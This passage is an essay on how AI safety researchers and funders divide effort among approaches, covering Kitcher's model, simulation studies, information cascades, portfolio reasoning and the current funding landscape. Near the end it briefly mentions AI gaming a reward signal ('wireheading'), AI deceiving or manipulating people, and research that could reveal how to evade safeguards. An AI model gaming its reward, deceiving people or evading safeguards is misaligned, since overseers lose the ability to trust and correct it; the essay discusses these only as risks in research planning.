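The group doesn't need to get the split exactly right. Any division with between 40 and 80 people on A gives at least a 70 percent chance of success. If the researchers were wrong about which approach is better, and B had the 60 percent chance and A the 30 percent, a group with 60 people on A would still succeed about 70 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a group with everyone on A. Someone modeling the consensus can therefore be useful with only a rough picture of who is working on what, as long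 as it reveals large imbalances.

These results depend on diminishing returns. If each new person helped as much as the one before, all 100 should join A. The results also assume that researchers are interchangeable, but someone trained in one approach may contribute little to another. The gain from splitting is large here because B might work when A can't. Splitting helps less when approaches tend to fail together.

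### Prizes and credit for being first

Kitcher's ruler doesn't exist, but selfish motives may help divide researchers among methods. Kitcher imagines a neighboring country where chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of getting the prize. A chemist will therefore leave a crowded method when the other method offers a better chance of winning.

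With A and B, prize-seekers would stop switching once 78 of them were on A and 22 on B. Each person on A would then have about a 0.71 percent chance of the prize, and anyone who switched to B would have slightly less. The group's chance of success would be about 71 percent, compared with 58 percent for the high-minded researchers who all joined A. A would still have about 18 people too many, because a newcomer to A gets a full share of its prospects even though the people already there would probably have succeeded anyway.

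Michael Strevens took up this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, scientists give all or nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens explains the rule as a way to distribute resources among research programs for society's benefit. Repeating a discovery usually adds little, so society has little reason to reward it. Scientists who expect nothing for coming second will consider how many people are already in a program as well as how promising it is.

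Felipe Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that this defense relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If many first results are wrong, society needs people to repeat the work, and the priority rule discourages them. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020), Rubin and Schneider consider how news of discoveries spreads through a community. They doubt that the rule regulates research as helpfully as Strevens describes and argue that it can put people at a disadvantage.

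Kitcher's prize goes to people whose method succeeded, but AI safety researchers get jobs and praise long before anyone knows whether their approach prevents harm. If mentors and employers mainly reward good work on agendas they already favor, ambition will push people toward A.

Prizes also fail when an approach needs a critical mass. Kitcher considers a different return function, in which the first few people achieve almost nothing, the next ones add a lot, and later ones add little. Suppose 40 people are enough to reach an approach's full potential. Any split between 40/60 and 60/40 then gives the group a 90 percent chance of success. But if everyone starts on A, one person who leaves for B raises the group's chance by only about 0.06 points and has almost no chance of winning the prize.

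Kitcher's remedy is for people to move together, as when the head of a laboratory changes direction and the students follow. In this example, a lab of 14 would improve its own chances of the prize by switching, and would raise the group's chance of success by more than 8 percentage points. So whether a newcomer should enter a neglected area alone depends on how the returns change as more people join. If early work is slow and expensive, a funder who can pay for a whole team is much better placed to fill the gap than a newcomer working alone.

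### Crowding the same blind spot

Suppose each of the 100 researchers reasons from first principles, alone, and concludes that A is twice as likely to work as B. If they choose on that basis, they will all join A and have a 58 percent chance of success, the same as if they had copied each other. Thinking independently spreads people out only when they reach different conclusions. johnswentworth guesses that about three-quarters of newcomers from machine learning begin with versions of one idea, which suggests that people often reach the same conclusion independently.

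Now suppose someone publishes a map of the field showing 100 people on A and nobody on B. Each researcher correctly works out that moving to B would help if the others stayed on A. If they all move at once, the chance of success falls from 58 to 29 percent. A year later, a new map shows nobody on A, so they all move back.

The economist Brian Arthur described this kind of trap in 1994, using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people decide each week whether to go, and they enjoy it only if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult each other and know only how many came in earlier weeks. No forecasting method can be right if everyone uses it, because everyone will go if they all predict a quiet night and stay home if they all predict a crowd. But when Arthur simulated people who used a variety of methods and dropped the ones that had been failing, attendance came to fluctuate around an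 average of 60.

Researchers can avoid this problem in several ways. They can move one at a time and check how many people are on each approach before each move, so that they stop near the best split. They can announce their plans. They can also choose at random. If each of the 100 went to B with probability 0.4, between 50 and 70 people would nearly always remain on A, and the group would have at least a 73 percent chance of success.

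The danger of crowding depends on the size of the gap. In the example, at least 80 of the 100 researchers would have to move before the group did worse than it did with everyone on A. That is unlikely in a field where people have jobs, skills and attachments to their topics. A small topic that could use five people is much easier to crowd if fifty newcomers with no commitments read the same map. Arthur's bargoers learn every week whether they guessed right, but a researcher may need a year or more to discover that forty others had the same idea.

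### Followers, mavericks and people who ignore both

In Kitcher's model, researchers already know how promising each approach is. In practice, they find out by trying approaches and reading about what others have tried. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated this with a map of 101 by 101 squares. Each square stands for one way of studying a topic, and similar approaches lie next to each other. A square's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn from that approach. The map has two hills, and the rest is flat and worthless. The scientists start at random places on the flat ground and know only what they and their near neighbors have explored.

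The model has three kinds of scientist. Controls ignore everyone else and climb when they find a slope. Followers prefer neighboring squares that others have visited and found to be good. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited, and turn back if they start going downhill. Very roughly, controls resemble people who reason from first principles, followers resemble people who defer, and mavericks resemble people who look for what the field has missed.

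The mavericks seemed to do much better than the others. Ten of them found both summits 99 percent of the time, in 80 steps on average. Ten controls usually found both too, but took about 6,000 steps, and ten followers never found both. When 10 mavericks joined 100 followers, the share of valuable squares the group explored rose from 7 to 15 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks were leading followers to better areas. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they suggested that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

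Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that coding mistakes had produced much of this result. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98 percent of the time. The followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was better than their own, but the program let them move to one that was equally good. A follower alone on flat ground therefore stepped back and forth between two squares forever.

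With these errors fixed, ten controls found both summits in every run, compared with 79 percent of runs for ten followers and 75 percent for ten mavericks. In groups of 100, the controls had explored 67 percent of the valuable squares after 200 steps, compared with 37 percent for mavericks and 23 percent for followers. Adding mavericks also no longer helped the followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23 percent of the valuable squares alone and 21 percent after 50 mavericks joined them.

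In the corrected simulation, the scientists who ignored everyone else did best of the three. But they started at random places, facing in random directions, so they covered different ground without trying to. People who come to AI safety from the same courses and forums start much closer together and would probably lose much of this advantage.

Alexander and colleagues also doubted that real research has the smooth hills of the original map. They built a version in which a scientist holds many beliefs, and the value of each belief depends on some of the others. When similar sets of beliefs had similar value, scientists who adopted each other's improvements made progress much faster, often in less than half as many steps. When a small change in beliefs could change their value by any amount, copying improvements didn't help. Nobody knows which kind of landscape AI safety has. In *Value of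 cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2017) extended the original simulation and found that diversity and learning from others helped only when the problems were hard enough.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, raised a different objection to the followers, which is that they spend much of their time repeating work whose results a real scientist could just read. In Thoma's simulation, nobody deliberately repeats work. Explorers go to unvisited squares far from other people's work, and extractors go to unvisited squares close to the best work they can see.

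When scientists could see and move only one square at a time, groups made up only of explorers did best. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15 percent of everything valuable on the map, while an even mix of explorers and extractors had found 8 percent. Once scientists could see and move at least three squares, mixed groups did best. Thoma suggests this was because extractors could then notice a successful explorer and reach the same area. When scientists could move anywhere, progress was slower again, apparently because the extractors neglected the lower hill once someone had found the higher one.

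This suggests that a person who finds a blind spot helps the field mainly when others hear about it and can switch. Looking for blind spots can also be bad for a researcher's career. At a range of ten squares, the average extractor found more than four times as much as the average explorer, even though the group needed both. Thoma thinks prestige and grants for novel work may be the reason anyone explores.

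### When hearing less helps

Someone who avoids the field's opinion may miss useful evidence but may also avoid the field's mistakes. Zollman (2007) found in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* that a simulated community was sometimes more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. They all know the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but as far as they know it might be 49.9 percent. Each doctor starts with a random opinion of the new drug. In every round, the doctors who favor the new drug give it to 1,000 patients, and the rest use the old one. All the doctors then update their opinions using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

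Only doctors who use the new drug produce evidence about it. If the drug is better but they all give it up after some unlucky results, they will never find out. When every doctor hears from every other, one bad batch of results can change all their minds at once. In a ring, where each doctor hears from only two neighbors, some will miss those results and keep testing. Zollman found that doctors in the ring took longer to agree but were more often right.

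Philosophers call what the ring preserves "transient diversity". Members of a group try different options long enough to learn which is best, and then agree. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that this is why many things, from stubborn members to noisy communication, help groups solve problems. But the diversity has to end eventually for the group to settle on the truth. In a later version of Zollman's model, a community whose members had both extreme opinions and little contact could stay divided indefinitely.

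Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a much wider range of parameter values. In a group of ten, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and they could detect none at 52.5 percent. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1 percent, the fully connected group found the better drug 99.1 percent of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring found it every time but took 1,977 rounds. Hearing from fewer colleagues helped only when learning was hard, because the group was small, the options were nearly equal or the doctors collected little data at a time.

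Other changes reverse the result. A well-connected group can do better when researchers still sometimes try the option they think is worse, or when some members are biased and only want to persuade the others. In a review of such models, Zollman (2025) concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

AI safety is a small field with noisy evidence, and its researchers read each other's posts within hours, so one discouraging result could turn many of them away from a good approach at once. But the doctors in the model start with different opinions and get clear results every round, which safety researchers seldom do. If all the doctors started out favoring the old drug, none would test the new one, and limiting communication between them would change nothing.

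Sharing less evidence would also be an odd response to a shortage of it. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer having some researchers keep investigating an option after it falls out of favor, or requiring more data before the group drops it. Either measure would protect an unpopular approach while letting everyone see all the results.

### How an information cascade forms

Zollman's doctors can see each other's data, but people often see only what others choose to do, and this can lead them into an information cascade. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch gave the classic account of such cascades in 1992.

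Suppose a new approach is equally likely to be good or bad. Researchers study it privately, one after another, and each gets a hint that is right 70 percent of the time. Each then publicly joins or declines, knowing earlier researchers' choices but not their hints.

Ana chooses first and joins because her hint is favorable. Ben infers this from her choice, gets a favorable hint himself, and joins too. Carla's hint is unfavorable, but she infers two favorable hints from the earlier choices. Her own hint cancels one of them, which leaves one favorable hint and a 70 percent chance that the approach is good, so she joins despite her own evidence. Dev learns nothing from Carla's choice, because she would have joined whatever her hint was. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him, so even if 100 people join, their choices reflect only the first two people's evidence.

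If Ben's hint had been unfavorable, the evidence would have been evenly balanced. The economists let such a person flip a coin, but here, for simplicity, Ben follows his own hint and declines. The next person would then be in the same position as the first. Any two people starting from that position have a 49 percent chance of both getting the right hint and a 9 percent chance of both getting the wrong one, so the group ends up in a mistaken cascade with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 percent. If the 100 researchers pooled their hints, they would almost never be wrong.

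The same thing can happen in the other direction. If two early researchers get misleading hints about a good approach, they decline to work on it, and everyone after them declines too. The approach then looks as though 100 people had considered and rejected it.

Everyone in this example behaves sensibly. The cascade forms because people see others' choices but not their reasons, and because they gain nothing by being different. Under Kitcher's assumptions, a researcher would have a reason to leave the crowd, since the 100th person adds so little. Cascades are also fragile. If Carla told people that her hint was unfavorable, and Dev's hint was unfavorable too, Dev would count two hints on each side and no longer have a reason to join. This supports Gregory Lewis's advice that people publish their own impressions before adjusting for anyone else's. Experiments can test how readily real people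 copy each other.

### When neglect is evidence against an idea

Suppose someone modeling the consensus finds an idea that five groups have declined to work on. Before learning this, she would have given it a 30 percent chance of being good. Groups often miss good ideas, so suppose each group declines a good idea 60 percent of the time and a bad one 90 percent of the time.

If one group has passed, the chance that the idea is good falls to

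(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.81, or about 22 percent.

If all five groups judged the idea independently, they would all pass on a good one with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, and on a bad one with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. The chance that the idea is good is then

(0.3 × 0.078) / (0.3 × 0.078 + 0.7 × 0.590), or about 5 percent.

But if one group judged the idea and the other four copied it, the five refusals are no more evidence than one, and the chance is still about 22 percent. If none of the groups ever considered the idea, the chance stays at 30 percent.

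She will rarely know which of these happened. If she starts out thinking independent judgment and copying are equally likely, the answer is about 16 percent, which is closer to the figure for copying. The groups' unanimity is itself a sign of copying, because five groups that judge separately will often disagree.

Whether the neglected idea has a 5 or a 22 percent chance of being good can decide whether she should work on it. Suppose she could instead join the 100 researchers who have split 60 and 40 between A and B, where she would add a little under 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success. Suppose also that the neglected idea would solve an equally important problem and that early researchers would help it as much as they help A and B. Being the first to work on it would then add about 0.7 points if it has a 22 percent chance of being good, but less than 0.2 if it has a 5 percent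 chance. She should work on it if its chance is above about 8 percent, which it is if the groups copied each other but not if they judged independently.

These numbers depend heavily on how well groups can tell good ideas from bad ones. A very selective funder might support 3 percent of good ideas and 1 percent of bad ones. Five independent refusals from such funders would lower the chance that an idea is good only from 30 to about 28 percent, because they turn down nearly everything. Neglect is much stronger evidence against an idea when it comes from people who would probably have taken it up if it were good.

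She can improve all of these estimates by asking the groups why they passed. If one group tried the idea and can describe what went wrong, she can judge the problem for herself and see whether anything has changed since. If another passed because nobody else was working on the idea, she should count that refusal as a copy.

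## Portfolio theory and the funding of AI safety research

Most researchers can work only on what somebody will pay for, so donors largely decide how the field divides itself among approaches. A donor who funds twenty projects can also choose ones that would fail for different reasons, which no single researcher can do. People who recommend this often call it a portfolio approach, a term borrowed from finance, where investors use portfolios for a somewhat different purpose.

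### Stocks and research bets

The economist Harry Markowitz founded modern portfolio theory in 1952. In his theory, an investor wants a high expected return and a low variance, which measures how far the actual return is likely to stray from the expected one. Suppose ten stocks have the same expected return, and each has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20 percent a year. An investor who divides her money equally among them has the same expected return as one who buys a single stock, but her standard deviation is only about 6 percent if the stocks move independently. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is about 15 percent, because a bad year for one stock tends to be a bad year for the rest.

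Unlike Markowitz's investor, a research funder usually wants the best chance that at least one approach works, because once one approach makes advanced AI safe, a second success adds much less. Low variance can therefore be a poor reason to choose a project. Suppose one project is certain to deliver a tenth of what is needed, and another has a 10 percent chance of delivering all of it. They deliver the same amount on average, so Markowitz's investor would choose the certain one. But if a tenth of a solution protects nobody, the funder should choose the other.

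Suppose a funder backs ten projects, each with a 10 percent chance of success. On average, one will succeed whether or not their outcomes are correlated, but the chance of at least one success depends heavily on whether they fail together.

| How the ten projects are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| All independent | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% |
| Two independent blocks of five, each succeeding or failing as a unit | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
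| All succeed or fail together | 10% |

A funder with two blocks of five grantees has, for this purpose, only two bets, so the number of grants is a poor measure of diversification. It would be more useful to ask what would have to be false about AI for each project to fail, and how many other projects would fail for the same reason.

### When to put everything on one bet

A donor who wants to do as much good as possible on average has no reason to diversify for its own sake. People diversify their savings because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help, but this reason doesn't apply to a donor trying to save lives. If program A prevents ten deaths for every million dollars and program B prevents nine, and neither becomes less effective as it grows, the donor should give all the money to A. This holds even if the donor is unsure of these figures, as long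 as they are the donor's best estimates.

Donors diversify mainly because returns diminish. Once A has hired the best people available, another million dollars may prevent only eight deaths, and B becomes the better choice.

Correlated failure has a similar effect. If all ten projects in the example succeed or fail together, an eleventh of the same kind adds nothing to the chance that at least one succeeds. An independent project with a 1 percent chance of success would add 0.9 percentage points, even though it is a tenth as likely to succeed as any of the others.

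Uncertainty is a reason to diversify if the donor can learn something and then move the money. Suppose there are ten independent approaches, each with a 10 percent chance of working. Fully pursuing one costs $10 million, but the first $1 million reveals whether it will work. A donor with $20 million could fully fund two approaches and have a 19 percent chance of success. Or the donor could start all ten, then spend $9 million finishing one that works, for a 65 percent chance. Real pilot projects reveal much less, so the advantage would be smaller.

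These are reasons to spread out the field's money as a whole. A $5,000 donation is too small to use up the best opportunity, so the donor can usually give it all to one project. But which project is best depends on what everyone else has funded, so even a small donor benefits from modeling the consensus.

### Krakovna's proposal

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposed spreading research across different assumptions about AI. Researchers disagreed, for example, about how closely future AI would resemble current systems. If the resemblance was close, they could learn a lot from experiments on today's AI, but otherwise they needed more theory. They also disagreed about whether to spell out what an AI should value or have it learn from human feedback, and about whether a general AI would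 be one unified agent or many separately trained parts.

Krakovna then looked for reasonable assumptions that few people were working under. These included the assumptions that AI would be built from separate parts, that it would use less popular learning algorithms, and that the future would resemble the present only moderately. By this standard, controversial research can be worth funding because few others share its assumptions. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cofounded by Yudkowsky, which relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

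A calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that advanced AI will resemble today's systems, and ten projects each have a 20 percent chance of success if it does and no chance if it doesn't. Each project has a 10 percent chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45 percent. If the funder replaces five of these projects with equally good ones that work only if AI turns out differently, the chance rises to 67 percent. Much weaker replacements would still help, as long as each had more than about a 5 percent chance of success in its own scenario, a quarter of the original projects' chance in theirs.

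The result depends on the 50 percent probability assigned to resemblance. Large language models have since become the main route to advanced AI, so it is reasonable to consider resemblance more likely now than in 2017. If the funder thought resemblance was 90 percent likely, replacing five of the ten projects with equally good ones for the other scenario would lower the chance of success from 80 percent to 67 percent.

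Krakovna also mentioned screening proposals for quality and then choosing among them by lottery. Reviewers can often reject bad proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones, and when they try, their shared tastes may decide the outcome. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy have both used lotteries like this for some grants. AI safety funders don't seem to have adopted the idea. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest covering more than twenty funders, describes none that uses a lottery. One program in the digest, grantmaking.ai, could easily have held one. It received 581 applications in 2026 and its reviewers endorsed 91, but it had money for only 33. A lottery would have given each endorsed project a 36 percent chance of funding.

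Lotteries would remove only one source of correlation, though. If 80 of the 91 endorsed projects had rested on the same assumption, about 29 of the 33 winners would have rested on it too. A funder who wants to fund projects that rest on several different assumptions has to reserve money for each or recruit different applicants.

### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) gives far more than anyone else. Manifund, a platform where people post projects for donors to fund, compiled these estimates, in millions of dollars.

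| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders combined | 17 | 53 |

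Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total. These shares are rough, because some money appears in two rows and much of the 2026 column consists of targets. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 2026. If the estimates are about right, Coefficient Giving's share of the funding is falling even though its giving is more than doubling.

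Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that the foundation and its main donor, Good Ventures, supplied a "concentrated share" of the field's funding, and that other donors could correct the foundation's blind spots. For example, the foundation had been slow to recognize that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. It was now catching up, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime. It also couldn't easily fund some of the opportunities it did recognize, because some conservative policy groups were a poor fit for Good Ventures and many grantees wanted most of their money to come from other sources.

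The foundation was recruiting donors when it wrote this, and it estimated that the projects it recommends to them do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. A donor who follows those recommendations may fill gaps that Good Ventures has to leave. But the donor won't correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots, because the same staff chose the projects. Donors who want to correct them need advisers who reach their own conclusions, and Coefficient Giving pointed donors to two, Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

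Counting funders can therefore be as misleading as counting grants. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The other $34 million came from the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. That round still added some independence, because the fund's twelve recommenders chose the projects. Lightcone Commons, a new program that Moskovitz and Tallinn also help fund, uses fifteen evaluators, including Yudkowsky, Ngo and Benson-Tilsen. The evaluators disagree about a great deal, but they already know the field's usual arguments.

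Coefficient Giving has also been making larger bets. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The foundation expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones," to concentrate on its most important bets. It recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

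Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. Resolution wants a critical mass of researchers who can work closely together, with enough computing power to automate part of their work. This is a sensible reason to concentrate money if small teams can't make progress on the problem, as in Kitcher's example of an approach that yields nothing until many people work on it. Resolution plans to work on several research areas, so the grant doesn't depend on a single idea. But one group of leaders will choose all of those areas, and a basic mistake in their thinking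 may undermine everything the grant funds.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. When it published its research agenda, UK AISI said it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates." In the agenda, it invites specialists in different disciplines to apply their own tools. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, for example, separates established problems from questions on which the institute knew of no earlier work. One of those questions is how quickly a model forgets its safety training when developers keep training it on other things, and whether anyone can prove a limit on that rate.

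OpenAI joined in February 2026 with $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), helping bring the total to over £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a portfolio argument for the grant. AI companies are well placed to do research that needs their best models and a lot of computing power. But progress toward AGI may depend on breakthroughs that change the problem, and today's main safety methods may not scale as expected. In that case, OpenAI argues, the world will need outside researchers who have been doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work." OpenAI is applying Krakovna's reasoning even though its own research depends on the popular assumption. It says its money doesn't influence which projects the fund chooses.

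According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed them all and shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty won grants, typically of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute described three of them:

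- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is developing "Scientist AI." One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive anyone.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. Among other things, they are studying whether people could influence an AI's behavior by controlling what it remembers.
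- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new method of training neural networks. Its behavior follows a known probability distribution, which may make it easier to predict what a network will learn and to steer it toward safer results.

These projects would probably fail for different reasons. Silverstein and Ganguli's training method might not work on large models, and the economists might assume too much about how AI systems respond to incentives, but neither failure would affect the other project. The fund also reached people outside the usual AI safety groups. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that two of its researchers were among four Canadians who won grants. But the fund also gave a grant to Bengio, who is one of the best-known people in AI and sits on its advisory board.

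The fund is small next to Coefficient Giving. At OpenAI's exchange rate, £27 million is about $36 million, so the Resolution grant alone is more than four times as large. The fund looked larger by comparison when it began. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, also Transformer's main funder, had given only about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for the same year, mainly because Transformer counted a much narrower set of projects.

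It is too early to judge the research, and the fund's future is uncertain. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) promised a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar program was unlikely in 2026. Researchers who moved into alignment because of the first round may need to find another funder before their ideas have been fairly tested.

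### Backing one's own taste

Donors can also diversify the field by disagreeing with each other. Richard Ngo gave away about $460,000 in 2025, after selling some shares from his time at OpenAI. About $360,000 was his own money, more than ten times what he had given in any earlier year. Manifund had given him the other $100,000 to distribute.

Ngo first gave to projects he thought the AI safety community as a whole should support. He gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, and about $25,000 to a public debate in London on whether AI could rapidly improve itself. He later decided he should have given Apart perhaps half as much and the debate nothing. Because he controls a tiny fraction of the community's money and has spent years developing unusual views, he now tries to fund work that excites him much more than it excites other donors. He remained happiest with his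 grants to people with whom he has his most productive research conversations, including Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who explores the behavior of language models through open-ended experiments. He has since decided that the best way to bet on his taste may be to hire research assistants for himself.

This approach fits Ngo's earlier proposal that the field should divide its resources among worldviews. Each donor can fully back one worldview, as long as other donors back different ones. The approach also draws on Ngo's long conversations with these researchers, which provide information that large foundations lack.

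Nobody can yet say whether his taste is good, because he changed his mind about grants within a year, before much research could succeed or fail. Donors who fund the people they enjoy talking to will also miss people they never meet. As more employees of AI companies become rich, their effect on the field will depend on whether their tastes differ. A hundred donors who work in the same few offices and read the same forums might make only a handful of independent bets.

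### Too little money, weak ideas and short deadlines

Splitting a budget among more projects doesn't always raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose a funder divides the budget for ten independent projects among twenty. If each now has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 64 percent, slightly lower than before. If half the original funding per project is too little for much progress, and each has only a 2 percent chance, it falls to 33 percent.

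One founder who tried to build a platform for automated safety research raised $125,000 in 2025. More than half of a sum that size goes to computing and contractors, and the rest pays two San Francisco salaries for at most six months. The founder burned out and closed the project in 2026, after Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget because the team had too little research experience. The founder later suspected that small grants can do more harm than good, because they keep people trying without giving them enough to succeed. But AI companies were building similar tools much faster, and the founder admits trying to do too much alone, so with more funding the project might still have failed and lost more money.

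Funders also run out of good proposals. If a funder already has ten independent projects, each with a 10 percent chance of success, another one raises the chance that at least one succeeds by about 3.5 percentage points. Ten extra projects with a 0.5 percent chance each would together add about 1.7 points, and someone has to evaluate all ten. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. Reading eighteen applications for every grant, as grantmaking.ai did, would be hard to justify if most were hopeless.

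Some funders have made it easier to give small grants. BlueDot Impact had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by November 2026, averaging about $3,000. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 people who can each approve grants from a personal budget of $400,000 to $500,000. A project needs to convince only one of them, so unusual ideas have a better chance than they would with a committee. Small-grant programs can still shrink or close, however. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, but it made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026, though a successor fund is now taking applications.

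Short deadlines can also make projects on different subjects fail together. A research program may need ten years, but Coefficient Giving's leadership thinks AI could transform the world within the next few. Suppose ten slow projects are otherwise independent and each has a 20 percent chance of success if it has time to finish, but there is a 50 percent chance that none will have time. The chance that at least one works is then 45 percent, the same as when ten projects shared one doubtful assumption. As in that case, the remedy is to fund a mix, with some work that could pay off quickly and some that would take longer. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans specifically for AI arriving soon, while its other teams cover a range of dates.

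Resolution argues instead that AI can now do enough of the theoretical work to make slow research fast. If so, some approaches that looked hopeless under short deadlines are worth reconsidering. But projects that all depend on AI assistance would share a new risk of failure.

A short deadline can also strengthen the case for funding several approaches at once. With decades available, researchers could try their favorite approach first and move on if it failed, but three years may not be enough time to try approaches one after another.

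### Bets that can do harm

An investor can lose only the money invested, but a research project can make the world worse than if nobody had funded it. It might help companies build dangerous AI sooner, or reveal how to evade a safeguard. Funding more projects raises the chance that at least one does serious harm, just as it raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of a hundred independent projects had a 1 percent chance of doing serious harm, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did.

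Adding more donors has a similar effect. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone. If they judge the action separately and imperfectly, the most optimistic person will go ahead, even if everyone else correctly thinks it is harmful.

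Suppose ten funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one will fund it is 65 percent. Bostrom and his coauthors call this problem the unilateralist's curse, and they recommend that funders defer to the group to some extent, for example by discussing the decision or accepting a majority vote. Funders could also correct for the curse on their own. A funder who is the only one of ten to like a risky project should suspect that she has made the mistake.

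Deference has a drawback here too. Requiring approval from three of the ten funders would cut the chance that the harmful project goes ahead from 65 to 7 percent. But if a good idea is so unusual that each funder has only a 20 percent chance of seeing its merit, the same rule would cut its chance of getting money from 89 to 32 percent. The rule therefore makes sense only for projects that could do serious harm. Most failed research only wastes money, and requiring agreement for all research would lose most of the benefit of having many donors.

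A funder considering a neglected project should find out why others declined it. If three funders declined it because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI, the next one should understand their reasoning before paying for it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried something like this in 2026. It asked a panel of nine outside organizations, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants that people thought might do more harm than good. The panel could not veto grants. The fund's administrator acknowledged that the round still had confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and said that some applications they had recommended did not go through.

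In *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, Roman Leventov raised the concern about harm in discussing AE Studio's search for neglected approaches. Like many people in effective altruism, AE Studio looked for problems that were large, solvable and neglected. Leventov wanted to also consider how likely the work was to backfire. He took the principle from the writer Nassim Taleb, who advises making many bets while limiting how much damage each can do.

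Leventov thought some of AE Studio's ideas looked dangerous by that test. One was to train AI on signals from people's brains, which he thought would invite "wireheading," or manipulating the signal instead of doing what it is supposed to reward. He compared developing brain–computer interfaces on a large scale to walking a tightrope over dystopia. He also pointed out that several writers had warned about interpretability, one of the field's most popular subjects, so his test can also be an argument against popular work.

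AE Studio replied that its original post had discussed such dangers, including that these interfaces could make malicious people more capable or teach AI how to manipulate human minds. It wanted to build the technology itself because its revenue from other work let it be careful without worrying about profit. That might make AE Studio a more responsible developer than its competitors, but it couldn't control what others did with its discoveries.

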